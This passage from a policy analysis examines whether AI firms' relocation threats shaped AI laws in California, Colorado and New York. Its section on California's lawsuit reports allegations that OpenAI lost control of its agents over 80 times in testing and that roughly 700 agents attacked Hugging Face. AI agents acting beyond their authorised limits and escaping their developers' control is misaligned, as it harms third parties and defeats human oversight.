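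In September, Newsom ordered a working group to suggest ways to strengthen the state's AI safety laws, including whether to require that developers be able to switch their models off, as SB 1047 would have done before he vetoed it. Anthropic responded with a letter dated October 15, proposing that independent evaluators report dangerous models to the attorney general, who could ask a court to block a model's release, internal use or further development. It also wanted outside auditors to work inside the leading developers, with companies paying into a state-run fund so that no auditor depended on the company it was checking. OpenAI sent its own letter on October 20, according to *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky* (Stanciuc, 2026). It supported shutdown controls and auditors inside companies, but not court orders to block risky models.

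Both companies were therefore asking for heavier duties than those in the law they already had to follow. Stanciuc doesn't mention either company warning that it might leave. OpenAI's position had changed more, since in 2024 it had opposed a bill whose central duties included being able to shut a model down. It later supported the audit law in Illinois as well.

The July attack probably explains more of this change than anything California did. But the change still weakens the claim that strict safety rules would drive developers out of the state, because two of those developers were asking the state for some of those rules.

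### The lawsuit against OpenAI

Bonta sued both the OpenAI foundation and the company on November 16, 2026, barely a year after signing the memorandum. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without proper safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. About 700 AI agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

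The suit relies on two laws that are older and more general than SB 53. One bans unfair and misleading business practices, and the other lets the state act against a public nuisance. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and to impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two defendants would together owe $400,000. If it counted each misled customer as a separate violation, the total could be thousands of times larger. But an order restricting how OpenAI tests its models could matter more to the company than either sum.

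OpenAI's reply to Attorney General Bonta's lawsuit did not mention moving. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a company spokesman who said the suit appeared "to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He added that OpenAI would keep working with Bonta's office.

A threat to leave would have made little sense. The suit concerns OpenAI's past conduct, which moving would not undo. OpenAI also could not count on friendlier treatment in other states. Florida's attorney general had sued it in June over the safety of ChatGPT, and 15 attorneys general led by Iowa's told it in August to preserve its records of the attack, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials related to Hugging Face* (2026).

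The lawsuit also shows that the memorandum had settled little. The memorandum entitled Bonta's office to quarterly meetings with senior OpenAI managers and timely information, yet in the complaint Bonta accuses the company of stonewalling his investigation. No court has ruled on the allegations. Still, Bonta was willing to sue OpenAI a year after he celebrated its promise to stay.

### The billionaires who did move

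Some technology founders did leave California over a tax. Proposition 40, a ballot measure, would have imposed a one-time 5% tax on the net worth of billionaires who lived in the state on January 1, 2026. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, started moving away before that date, according to Newsweek's *California voters reject billionaire tax, exposing democratic divide* (2026).

A billionaire who really moved before the deadline would owe no tax, so s was 1. For the model, this is the most important difference between the tax and the AI safety laws. The comparison is imperfect, because the tax was also thousands of times larger than any fine under SB 53, and one person can move much more easily than a company. Google itself kept its California headquarters.

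Voters rejected the measure in November 2026, by 52.9% to 47.1% as of the November 9 count. Newsom had opposed it, warning that it would drive away the richest residents. The state depends heavily on their income tax, and ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026) reports that some health organizations feared a mass exodus. Opponents raised about ten times as much money as supporters, including more than $100 million from Brin, so the result doesn't show how many voters believed the warning.

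Economists disagreed about how much the departures would cost the state. A paper from the Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford, estimated that nearly 30% of the wealth subject to the tax had already left. It projected that the tax would raise about $30 billion but leave the state $38.9 billion worse off after lost income tax is included. A paper co-written by one of the measure's drafters estimated that the tax could raise about $100 billion. It also found that California's billionaires pay about $3.2 billion a year in state income tax, which limits how much the state could lose each year if they left.

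In October 2026 Meta disclosed that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had committed to keep living in California for eight years in return for shares he could sell to pay the tax without losing control of the company. Like OpenAI's promise to Bonta, the commitment has an exception, for "material unforeseen circumstances."

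## Colorado: Palantir's departure and the rewritten AI Act

Palantir, a data analysis company, moved its headquarters from Denver to the Miami area in February 2026 without giving a reason. Three months later, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law, which Palantir had listed among its business risks. Some opponents of the law concluded that it had driven Palantir away. But the new headquarters was a suite in a co-working space, and Colorado's governor had wanted to change the law since the day he signed it.

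### What the 2024 act required

The Colorado AI Act targeted discrimination rather than safety. It covered "high-risk" systems, meaning AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, an important decision about someone's job, schooling, housing, loan, insurance, health care, legal services or government services. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined discrimination to include unlawful "impact" as well as treatment, so a system could discriminate without anyone intending it to.

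The act divided the duties between developers, who build such systems, and deployers, the businesses that use them. If a large Denver employer bought software to rank job applicants, the developer would have had to take reasonable care to protect applicants from foreseeable discrimination, explain to the employer how it had tested the software for bias, and publish a summary of how it managed the risk. The employer would have had to run a risk management program, assess the software's impact every year, and give rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. Either company would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general after learning that the software had caused discrimination.

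### The governor's doubts

Governor Jared Polis signed the act on May 17, 2024, but told lawmakers in a letter that he was "concerned about the impact this law may have on an industry" important to the state. He also disliked the idea of different rules in different states. The Colorado Sun (2024) reported speculation that he would veto the bill. He said he was comfortable signing it because it would not take effect until February 2026, which left time for changes.

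The Colorado Technology Association, which represents more than 300 companies, complained that the act's definition of AI could describe all software. It also objected that people could appeal any decision they disliked, since they could not know whether the software had discriminated. The association thought this burden would discourage developers from doing business in Colorado. In AFSA's *SB24-205 Industry Letter to Gov. Jared Polis* (2024), written a week after the signing, a group of trade associations warned of harm to AI startups and the state's economic growth.

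Consumer advocates wanted a stronger law. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told the Sun that the enforcement provisions were very weak and the small-business exemption far too broad. He still considered the bill as good as he could hope for, because it grew out of model legislation written by a human resources software company. Industry was divided over the bill. Workday, which sells such software, congratulated Polis on it but said it had not worked with Colorado's lawmakers.

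Within a month of the signing, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's main sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, publicly promised to revise it. They planned to narrow the definition of AI and to rely less on advance disclosure and more on investigations after the fact. In 2025 the legislature moved the start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026, giving itself another session to find a compromise. That August, Weiser, who would have had to enforce the law, warned that it could push businesses elsewhere, according to Broadband Breakfast's *State AG Warns Colorado AI Bill Could Drive Innovation Out of State* (2025).

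### A headquarters in a co-working space

Palantir announced its move on February 17, 2026, in a one-sentence post on X. The company had moved to Denver from Palo Alto, California, in 2020 and become Colorado's largest publicly traded company. Polis told reporters that nobody had notified him (The Colorado Sun, 2026). Palantir's new address was a co-working space in Aventura, about 17 miles north of downtown Miami, according to Bloomberg Law's *Palantir Decamps to Miami Co-Working Space in Surprise Move* (2026).

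Palantir's annual report, the *Form 10-K*, came out the same day and suggests that little else had moved. It still lists Denver among the company's main leased offices, has a Denver area code in the phone number on its cover, and refers in one passage to "our Colorado headquarters." Palantir was incorporated in Delaware, so the move did not change which state's corporate law governed it.

It is unclear how many employees moved, if any. Polis first thought that as many as 600 people worked for Palantir in Colorado, directly or indirectly, but company executives later told him the figure was about 500. The Common Sense Institute, a Colorado think tank, then estimated that the state would lose $178 million in output if 90 workers relocated, according to The Gazette's *Palantir exit could deal $178M blow to Colorado economy*. But an editorial in the Denver Gazette (2026) gave the number of relocating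 workers in the same study as 724.

A loss of $178 million would be almost $2 million for each of 90 workers, or about $246,000 for each of 724. The larger headcount is more plausible given the size of the loss, but it exceeds the number of employees Palantir told Polis it had in the state. The estimate also assumes that the staff would leave, and Palantir did not tell the Miami Herald how many people it planned to relocate or whether it would keep its Denver offices.

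A headquarters in this sense is the address a company gives regulators for its "principal executive offices." Palantir could change it by doing little more than renting a suite and filing some paperwork. M in the earlier model was therefore close to zero, and almost any benefit could have justified the move. This makes the move very weak evidence of how much Colorado's AI law, or anything else, was costing the company.

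The state also loses little when a company moves only its official headquarters. Complete Colorado's *Palantir's sudden exit indicates trouble ahead for Colorado* (2026), an opinion article, estimates that 250 to 400 Palantir employees would pay between $1.8 million and $3 million a year in Colorado income tax. Colorado still collects that tax from everyone who kept working in Denver.

Nor did the new address free Palantir from the AI Act, which applied to anyone doing business in Colorado.

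### Why Palantir may have left

In the Complete Colorado article, Vanessa Rutledge of the Independence Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote that Palantir "made no bones about what prompted the move." Her evidence was a sentence about the AI Act in the annual report. But that sentence appears in a section of about 50 pages on business risks and doesn't mention the move.

Palantir wrote there that Colorado's law shared language and several provisions with the European Union's AI Act. It also mentioned AI laws in California, Utah and Texas, and warned that complying with such laws might be "difficult, onerous, and costly." The Gazette noted that Palantir had also cited the Colorado law in its previous annual report. The company stayed in Denver for another year after that report.

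The same section warns investors about drought, heat waves and wildfires at the Colorado headquarters, so Rutledge's method could also support the conclusion that Palantir moved to Florida because of climate change.

The passages newspapers quoted from the report give no reason for the move, and Palantir did not answer questions about it. Protests are a plausible reason. Palantir sells software to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that carries out deportations, and demonstrators gathered at Palantir's Denver offices on January 31, less than three weeks before the announcement. Miami Herald's *Anti-ICE protests were a ‘risk factor’ for tech firm* (2026) found that Palantir had also mentioned protests in its previous annual report, but the new report added that responding to them could raise its operating expenses. The company's move from Palo Alto in 2020 had also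 followed protests over its work for ICE. Denver activists celebrated the departure as their own victory. Florida has stricter laws on demonstrations than Colorado.

Taxes may have mattered to Palantir's leaders. Florida has no personal income tax, while Colorado taxes income at 4.4% and was considering higher rates on higher incomes. But an executive saves that money only by living in Florida, not by renting an office there. Peter Thiel, the co-founder and chairman, had announced in late 2025 that he was moving his investment firm to Miami. Alex Karp, the chief executive, bought a monastery near Snowmass for $120 million that December, so he seems less eager to leave Colorado.

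The protests and Thiel's own move fit the timing of Palantir's departure better than the AI Act does. The act had not taken effect, the officials responsible for it had promised to soften it, and Palantir could not have avoided it by moving. Kelly Caufield, who runs the Common Sense Institute, thinks Colorado's growing body of regulation, including the act, was part of the decision to leave. That is possible, especially if Palantir's leaders disliked the state's politics.

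Even if the act drove Palantir out, the case would be weak evidence about frontier AI developers, because Palantir's main AI product connects customers to language models that other companies built.

### Warnings from other companies

The complaints grew louder that spring. More than 300 business leaders said that burdensome regulation was holding back growth and that dozens of companies were leaving, according to the Wall Street Journal's *Entrepreneurs Flocked to Colorado. Now Red Tape Is Driving Some Away* (2026). PYMNTS's *Colorado, Once a Startup Haven, Now Faces Exodus* (2026) reports that the state chamber of commerce counted 98 companies lost since 2019.

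That count combines companies that left with companies that considered Colorado and chose another state. It also begins five years before Polis signed the AI Act, so the act can't explain much of it. The 98 companies average about 14 a year over roughly seven years. According to the Journal, the region between Boulder and Colorado Springs produced a new startup every 72 hours during the 2010s, or about 120 a year. Polis told the Journal that "far more" companies were moving in than leaving, and that Colorado had 21 startups worth at least $1 billion.

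Blake Scholl, the chief executive of Denver-based Boom Supersonic, came closest to making a siting threat. He said that North Carolina and Texas "would love to have us" and added, "We might leave." PYMNTS quotes him in an article mainly about the AI Act, but the Denver Gazette's *Supersonic jet maker says engines can power data centers* links his remark to restrictions on data centers in Denver and Colorado. Boom, which is developing a supersonic passenger plane, is adapting its jet engine to generate electricity for data centers, so it has a direct interest in those restrictions. The AI Act would probably have affected Boom only as an employer, if it used AI to make hiring decisions.

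State representative Brianna Titone, who co-sponsored the 2024 act, called the talk of relocation "a scare tactic." The evidence mostly supports her on the AI Act. Business leaders were unhappy about much more than AI, and a report described in the Denver Gazette also blames the state's limits on greenhouse gases and a paid family leave program that voters approved in 2020. A company that objects to all of these laws has little reason to stay just because the legislature rewrites one of them.

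### What the new law dropped and kept

Legislators introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 1, 2026, and passed it on May 12, according to Digital Policy Alert. Polis signed it two days later. It applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027.

| Duty | 2024 act | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Developers and deployers take reasonable care | No such duty, though existing discrimination laws still apply |
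| Risk management program | Deployers must have one | Dropped |
| Impact assessments | Every year, and within 90 days of a major change | Dropped |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | Dropped |
| Information for deployers | Uses, limits, training data and tests for bias | Uses, limits, training data and instructions for human review |
| Notice to the person affected | Before the decision | Before the decision; a prominent public notice is enough |
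| Explanation of an unfavorable decision | Main reasons, the AI's role and the data used | The decision and the tool's role, within 30 days; more detail on request |
| Correcting wrong data | Yes | Yes |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, if commercially reasonable |
| Chance to fix a violation | A defense for companies that follow a recognized risk framework and correct problems | 60 days after a warning in most cases, until 2030 |

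Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes the notices and explanations as new obligations, but the 2024 act already required versions of both. The new law mostly removes the duties meant to prevent discrimination and keeps the rights of people who receive an unfavorable decision.

The Denver employer from the earlier example must still tell applicants that it uses software to rank them. A rejected applicant can ask for reconsideration by a trained person who has the authority to overturn the result and doesn't simply defer to the software. But the act no longer requires the employer to check whether the software rejects older applicants more often than younger ones. A single applicant could hardly discover such a pattern, because that requires comparing many decisions.

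The new law is tougher on developers in one respect. If an applicant sues under Colorado's existing discrimination laws, the court must divide the fault between the employer and the developer. Neither can use a contract to pass the cost of its own fault to the other, because the new law makes such clauses void.

The technology association got part of what it had asked for in 2024. The law now excludes tools that only summarize or organize information for a person to review, and it covers a system only if its output affects the decision. The association's other main complaint was that people could ask for a review of any unfavorable decision without showing that the software discriminated, and the law still allows this.

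Adam Burrows, a venture capital executive, called the bill "a massive improvement" over the 2024 act. Labor and consumer advocates also backed it, arguing that the public might trust AI more if companies were held accountable. Titone was among its sponsors.

### What caused the rewrite

Palantir can't have forced the rewrite of Colorado's AI Act by threatening to leave, because it left without warning anyone or making any demands. At most, its departure made officials take other companies' warnings more seriously.

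xAI, the only frontier developer in the dispute, sued instead, arguing that the 2024 act was unconstitutional and harmful to innovation. The Justice Department later joined the lawsuit. Such a suit works equally well for a company with no offices or data centers to remove from the state.

On April 27, 2026, a federal court granted a joint request from Weiser and xAI to block enforcement of the act while the case continued, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026). The court had not decided whether the act was constitutional. The order barred Weiser from enforcing the act, or any replacement passed that session, until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction. xAI had until June 11 to file that request against the new law.

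The order also made replacing the act much less urgent, because Weiser could not enforce it on June 30 and legislators could have waited for the court. They instead passed the replacement by a large majority within two weeks of introducing it, which suggests most of them wanted the change anyway. They may also have hoped a milder law would be easier to defend.

Polis's doubts explain the rewriting of the AI Act better than the lawsuit does. They came almost two years before the Justice Department joined the case, and a task force he appointed developed the new framework. The federal government also didn't have to pressure him into retreating. He told the Journal that he generally agreed with the White House's effort to override state AI laws.

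His doubts alone don't explain why the revision succeeded in 2026 after the legislature had settled for a delay in 2025. By 2026, the lawsuit, the federal campaign against state AI laws, Palantir's move and a louder business lobby had added pressure. Timing may have mattered as much as any of these. The 2024 act was due to take effect soon after the 2026 session ended, so when legislators began work that year, before the court stepped in, the session looked like their last chance to change the act before it took effect.

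Talk of relocation probably helped get the AI Act rewritten, mainly because officials repeated it themselves. More than 200 business and technology leaders wrote to Polis and other politicians to warn that Colorado was becoming less competitive, and Polis asked to sign the letter himself (The Gazette's *State business leaders, Polis send warning as companies leave*). In the model's terms, he put a low value on the law (B) from the start, so the warnings gave him a public argument for doing what he already wanted rather than a threat to yield to.

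Connecticut is a rough comparison. Its 2024 bill influenced Colorado's but failed, reportedly after the governor threatened a veto. On May 29, 2026, two weeks after Colorado scaled back its law, Connecticut enacted an AI law with targeted requirements for several uses of the technology, according to *Connecticut Enacts AI Framework While Colorado Scales Back Landmark AI Law* (2026). Trump's executive order applied to both states, so it can't by itself explain why Colorado scaled back its law. In both states, the governor objected to a broad bill well before Palantir changed its headquarters address.

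## New York: a state that paused data centers

Colorado lost little more than an address when Palantir left. A large AI data center is worth much more, but a company that threatens to withhold one assumes that the state wants it. New York is a test case for that assumption, because Governor Kathy Hochul weakened the state's frontier AI law in March 2026, then in July stopped the state from issuing environmental permits for the largest new data centers.

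### What a gigawatt costs and what it brings

The industry measures data centers by the electricity they can use. Most older ones use no more than 1 or 2 megawatts (MW), while developers of new AI projects generally request more than 100 MW from the grid and sometimes nearly 1,000 MW, or one gigawatt, according to *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, 2026).

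Estimates of the cost of building a gigawatt of data center capacity vary widely. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports estimates of about $35 billion from the research firm Bernstein and $50 billion to $60 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia. Foxconn, which assembles the servers, expects a cost of up to $47 billion with Nvidia's newer chips, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*.

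Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI data centers, estimates that owning and running a gigawatt of capacity costs about $8.5 billion a year. Its assumptions about price and usage imply an electricity bill of roughly $590 million, or 7% of the total. Most of the rest goes to chips and buildings. The chips become outdated within a few years even if unused, so an owner should care more about getting power soon than about getting it cheaply.

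Connecting a data center to the power grid can take longer than building it. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. But in 2024 Dominion Energy, the main utility in northern Virginia, warned that large new data centers might wait up to seven years for a connection. Land and fiber-optic cables also matter, but a company can usually buy land or lay cable faster than a utility can build transmission lines.

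Data centers create few permanent jobs relative to their cost. A $19.4 billion data center proposed for Genesee County, in western New York, would employ only about 125 people once it opened, or one for every $155 million invested. Building it would take thousands of workers, which is why building unions tend to support such projects.

Property tax can be worth much more. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has more data centers than anywhere else, gets over 30% of its revenue from them, according to the blog Awesome Capital (2025). Few places could expect a similar share, because Loudoun has been adding data centers for decades.

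States also give up much of the tax revenue. Epoch AI sets sales tax at zero in its cost model because most states exempt data center equipment. Bernstein estimates that computing hardware makes up about 58% of a data center's cost, or $20 billion per gigawatt. At New York's 4% state sales tax rate, exempting that hardware would save the owner about $800 million per gigawatt, with further savings each time the chips were replaced. The largest fine for a first violation of New York's AI safety law is $1 million. A state can therefore do far more to attract or repel data centers with its tax code than with a law like that.

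### Where the largest AI data centers are

In late November 2026, Epoch AI covered 99 large AI data centers with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing. The five largest account for 28% of that power.

| Data center | State | Owner | Power for computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW |
| New Carlisle (used by Anthropic) | Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW |
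| Stargate Abilene (used by OpenAI) | Texas | Oracle | 824 MW |
| Prometheus | Ohio | Meta | 676 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Georgia | Microsoft | 636 MW |

Texas has the most sites with 15, followed by Ohio and Virginia with seven each, and Nebraska and Iowa with four each. These five states don't include California, New York or Illinois, the three whose frontier safety laws are at issue here. If no other state has more than four sites, those three have at most 12 of the 99 between them.

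The next generation of data centers follows the same pattern. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the five sites with the largest planned capacity are in Wisconsin, Indiana, New Mexico, Louisiana and Tennessee. The exact order could be wrong, because the figures are estimates from satellite images and permits, and about one in five is off by a factor of more than 1.4. Epoch AI also leaves out most older and smaller sites, but it is unlikely to have missed a very large one in California, because data centers of that size are difficult to hide.

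The safety laws can't explain this map, because companies had chosen nearly all of the largest current sites before California passed the first of these laws in September 2025. Epoch AI notes that new sites cluster near major power infrastructure and fiber networks in the Midwest and South.

A developer can't threaten to move its largest data centers out of California or New York, because they were never there. It could only threaten not to build future ones there, and it would probably have built those in Texas or Ohio anyway.

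### What it would cost to abandon New Carlisle

Suppose Indiana copied New York's safety law, and Anthropic and Amazon threatened to leave New Carlisle because of it. In May 2026, Tech Jack Solutions, citing Epoch AI, put the cost of the site at $35 billion. Amazon has announced lower figures, $11 billion for this site and another $15 billion for other campuses in northern Indiana.

Bernstein estimates that about 42% of a data center's cost is physical infrastructure, such as the building, cooling and power equipment. If New Carlisle is similar, about $15 billion of its cost would be in infrastructure that is hard to move.

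| Choice or penalty | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Leave the finished building empty for a year, before buying the chips | $1.9 billion |
| Shut the site for a year with the chips installed | $8 billion |
| Abandon the building and its equipment | Up to $15 billion, plus the delay |
| Largest fine for a first violation | $1 million |
| Largest fine for each later violation | $3 million |

The first figure uses Epoch AI's assumption that each dollar spent on a building costs its owner about 13 cents a year. The second takes Epoch AI's yearly cost per megawatt and subtracts the cost of the electricity the site would no longer use. Both are rough. For example, Epoch AI's model assumes Nvidia chips, but Amazon uses its own, which may be cheaper.

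If moving freed the companies from the law, they would also save the cost of complying. Even if compliance cost $20 million a year (an invented figure), the cheapest of these delays would cost as much as 95 years of compliance. Moving also would not free Anthropic from a law like New York's as long as it had customers in the state. In the earlier model's terms, M is in the billions, C is in the millions and s is close to zero, so Indiana could safely ignore the threat.

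A threat to build the rest of the site elsewhere would be harder to dismiss. Epoch AI expects New Carlisle to grow to 1,925 MW by 2028, and at Bernstein's price the remaining 888 MW would cost about $31 billion. Amazon could move some of that capacity without abandoning anything it has already built. But it would need another site with available power, and a company that already has a grid connection would be foolish to give it up to avoid an audit.

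### How the RAISE Act shrank

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Assembly Member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, in June 2025. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* reports that amendments before passage removed an outside audit and protection for employees who report risks, but Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) attributes both cuts to the 2026 amendment.

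New York governors can wait until the end of the year to act on a bill and can ask for changes as a condition of signing it. In December, Hochul sent the sponsors a copy of the AI bill that crossed out the whole text and replaced it almost word for word with California's SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). The two sides reached an agreement on December 19, and the legislature wrote it into law the following March.

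| Provision | Passed in June 2025 | Hochul's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
| Deadline for reporting most serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Largest fine, first violation | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Largest fine, later violations | $30 million | $1 million | $3 million |

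The sponsors won back other provisions besides the deadline. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that developers must describe their safety measures in "detail" and explain how they will "handle" risks, where Hochul's draft had said "approach". The state also gets a new AI office with broader authority than California's regulator. Cooley adds that the office can write further rules, so the law could become stricter without another vote.

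The loss of the release ban mattered most for safety, because it was the only provision that could have stopped a developer from releasing a dangerous model. A less visible change to the rules on reporting theft may also matter. The original act required developers to report the theft of a model's weights, which a thief could use to run the model without the developer's safeguards. According to San Francisco Public Press, the final wording requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury, by which time a warning would be of little use.

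The act originally applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for their models. It now applies to those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so a well-funded laboratory with few sales could train a very powerful model and avoid the heaviest duties.

### Plenty of lobbying and no clear threat to leave

No frontier developer seems to have publicly threatened to leave New York or cancel a building there over the RAISE Act. The two closest warnings were about the state's economy in general, and neither named a company that would leave. An advertisement from a group that included universities and technology companies said the act would slow an industry "powering 400,000 high-tech jobs and major investments," according to The Verge's *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged*. An amNewYork opinion article, *AI Research and Investment Face Regulatory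 Headwinds if RAISE Act Becomes Law*, warned that the act could drive developers away.

Some critics predicted that companies would withdraw their models from New York. Bores considered this unlikely because New York has the third-largest economy of any state, according to The Decoder. OpenAI, Google and Meta had not commented publicly on the bill at that point. Google could have made a real siting threat because it has thousands of employees in Manhattan.

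The industry had other ways to pressure Hochul, who was running for reelection in 2026. Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others, donated to her campaign and attacked Bores, who was running for Congress. An affiliate ran an ad saying Bores's bill would "cost New York jobs." A separate industry group spent at least $300,000 opposing AI regulation in the state in 2025, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*.

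The investor Ron Conway, who opposed the bill, and Tech:NYC, a trade group, held fundraisers for Hochul. A Tech:NYC representative had said the group wanted the act to look more like California's law, and David Dayen of The American Prospect, a liberal magazine, pointed out that Hochul's proposal did that. Supporters of the act also raised money for her. Dayen's sources suggested that she kept the bill on her desk for months to get as much as possible from both sides.

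The lobbying therefore explains the cuts better than fear of losing offices or data centers does. Gounardes said he "felt a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists during the final negotiations, and described advertisements and text messages, not plans to move. A desire for uniform rules also contributed to the cuts. Hochul could copy a law that California's Democratic governor had already signed and still present herself as tough on AI.

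New York does not disclose the details of these negotiations, so private threats can't be ruled out. Public opinion gave Hochul little reason to weaken the act. Polls found that 84% of New Yorkers supported it, and 73 of the 79 letters that legislators received were in favor. The industry still got most of what it wanted, without committing to leave.

### The pause on permits

Hochul signed Executive Order No. 62 on July 14, 2026, making New York the first state to pause large data centers statewide. The order stops the Department of Environmental Conservation from issuing discretionary permits for any data center that can use 50 MW or more. During the pause, another agency will study how data centers affect the grid, water, air quality and nearby communities.

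The law firm Foley & Lardner explains that the pause doesn't affect projects whose applications were complete before July 14 or those that need only local permits. It also exempts data centers used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or certain research. Hochul has said the pause will last about a year, but the order sets no deadline.

The order's stated reason for the pause is that ordinary customers should not pay for the grid upgrades that large data centers need. As of May 2026, companies had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centers to New York's grid, including more than 8 gigawatts requested in 2025. New York City's peak demand, by comparison, is about 11 gigawatts. The order doesn't mention AI safety, and it came too late to have influenced the RAISE Act.

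Many legislators wanted to go further. On June 4 they had passed a one-year pause on data centers of 20 MW or more, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* says the bill would also create separate electricity and water rates for data centers and protect workers who build them. A Hochul aide called the bill "complicated" and said an order was the fastest way to act. Hughes's *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul* (2026) reports that the bill was still awaiting Hochul's decision in early September. Hodgson Russ, another law firm, expected a veto by the end of the year.

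Food & Water Watch, an environmental group, had originally proposed a three-year pause. But the plumbers' and pipefitters' union said the order would kill "good-paying union jobs," and Hochul's Republican opponent, Bruce Blakeman, wanted local governments to make their own deals with technology companies.

### What New York gave up

The governor has already ordered a pause on new data centers, so a company can't put pressure on New York by threatening not to build one during the pause. If officials think a new data center would raise electricity bills by more than it brings in taxes and wages, they would rather not have it, and threatening to withhold it can't work.

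Hochul has not gone that far. Her order also tells state officials to advise local governments on negotiating benefits from data centers, such as child care or direct payments, so she seems to want data centers on better terms rather than none at all. A company could still threaten to stay away after the pause ends, but the threat would work only if the company offered something the state valued more than the power it used.

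New York also had little existing data center capacity to lose. More than 130 data centers operate in the state, but only four are very large, or "hyperscale," according to Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation*. The New York and New Jersey market together had 657 MW in operation at the end of 2025, about 6% of Virginia's 11,275 MW. Izaguirre (2026) noted in *New York, a state without nearly any data centers* that the biggest companies had not yet made New York a destination.

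Companies had applications pending for 39 more hyperscale data centers, and building 12 gigawatts would cost about $420 billion at Bernstein's price per gigawatt. Developers would never have built much of this, because they often ask for power in several places before choosing one. But the Genesee County project was a specific proposal, and Hochul's staff said they expected the pause to affect any project that still needed a state permit (Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order*).

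In Maine a single project had the opposite effect. The legislature approved a moratorium in April 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it would have blocked a data center in a town that had struggled since its mill closed. Maine had even fewer data centers than New York, so the small size of the existing industry can't by itself explain New York's pause. Mills could point to a town that badly wanted the investment, while the project in Genesee County also worried some of its neighbors.

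### Voters against data centers

Opposition to data centers had become common by the time New Yorkers voted for governor on November 3, 2026. That day, voters in ten states considered 41 local measures about data centers, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects.

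Ohio had 21 of the measures, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Granville, Piqua and several other towns banned data centers entirely, while others banned only those using more than 25 MW. Illinois had seven measures. One Wisconsin community now requires voters to approve any development costing more than $450 million.

*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that 77% of voters across all the measures opposed data centers, and that citizens rather than officials had started more than half of the campaigns. An organizer in Florida told Mahoney that people kept bringing up their utility bills. Towns where residents are already angry are more likely to hold such votes, so the 77% doesn't represent the whole country. But a Gallup poll published in May found that nearly three-quarters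 of Americans opposed data centers in their own area. In Ohio, which has among the most AI data centers, 71% favored a temporary ban on new ones.

These votes weaken any threat to withhold a data center, because voters in 2026 may credit a politician for losing one. In 2015, by contrast, Indiana's politicians feared that voters would blame them for lost jobs.

Companies can still build elsewhere, since most of the country has no ban. Texas alone has more of the sites Epoch AI covers than Ohio and Virginia combined. Fortune (2026) reported that the largest technology companies planned to spend $725 billion in 2026, mostly on data centers, and that opponents delayed or blocked at least 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter. A delayed project may still go ahead, and a blocked one may move to a county that will accept it. States therefore still compete for data centers, but each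 refusal leaves the remaining hosts with fewer rivals and more bargaining power.

### What a host can demand

Once a company has built a data center, it has little choice but to accept reasonable new conditions. New York's legislators tried to use this advantage in a bill that would set energy-efficiency goals for both existing and new data centers. Companies that expanded an existing site by 20 MW or more would also have to pay for community benefits (Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*). For new construction, developers would have to pay prevailing wages and use American iron and steel.

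Some states are also becoming less generous with tax breaks. Hochul wants to repeal New York's sales tax exemption for data centers, and in June 2026 Arizona stopped granting new exemptions for three years. A state that keeps its exemption can attach a clawback, which makes a company repay a tax break if it leaves early or creates fewer jobs than it promised. If the owner of a gigawatt data center had to repay $800 million in sales tax when it left, moving would cost it $800 million more.

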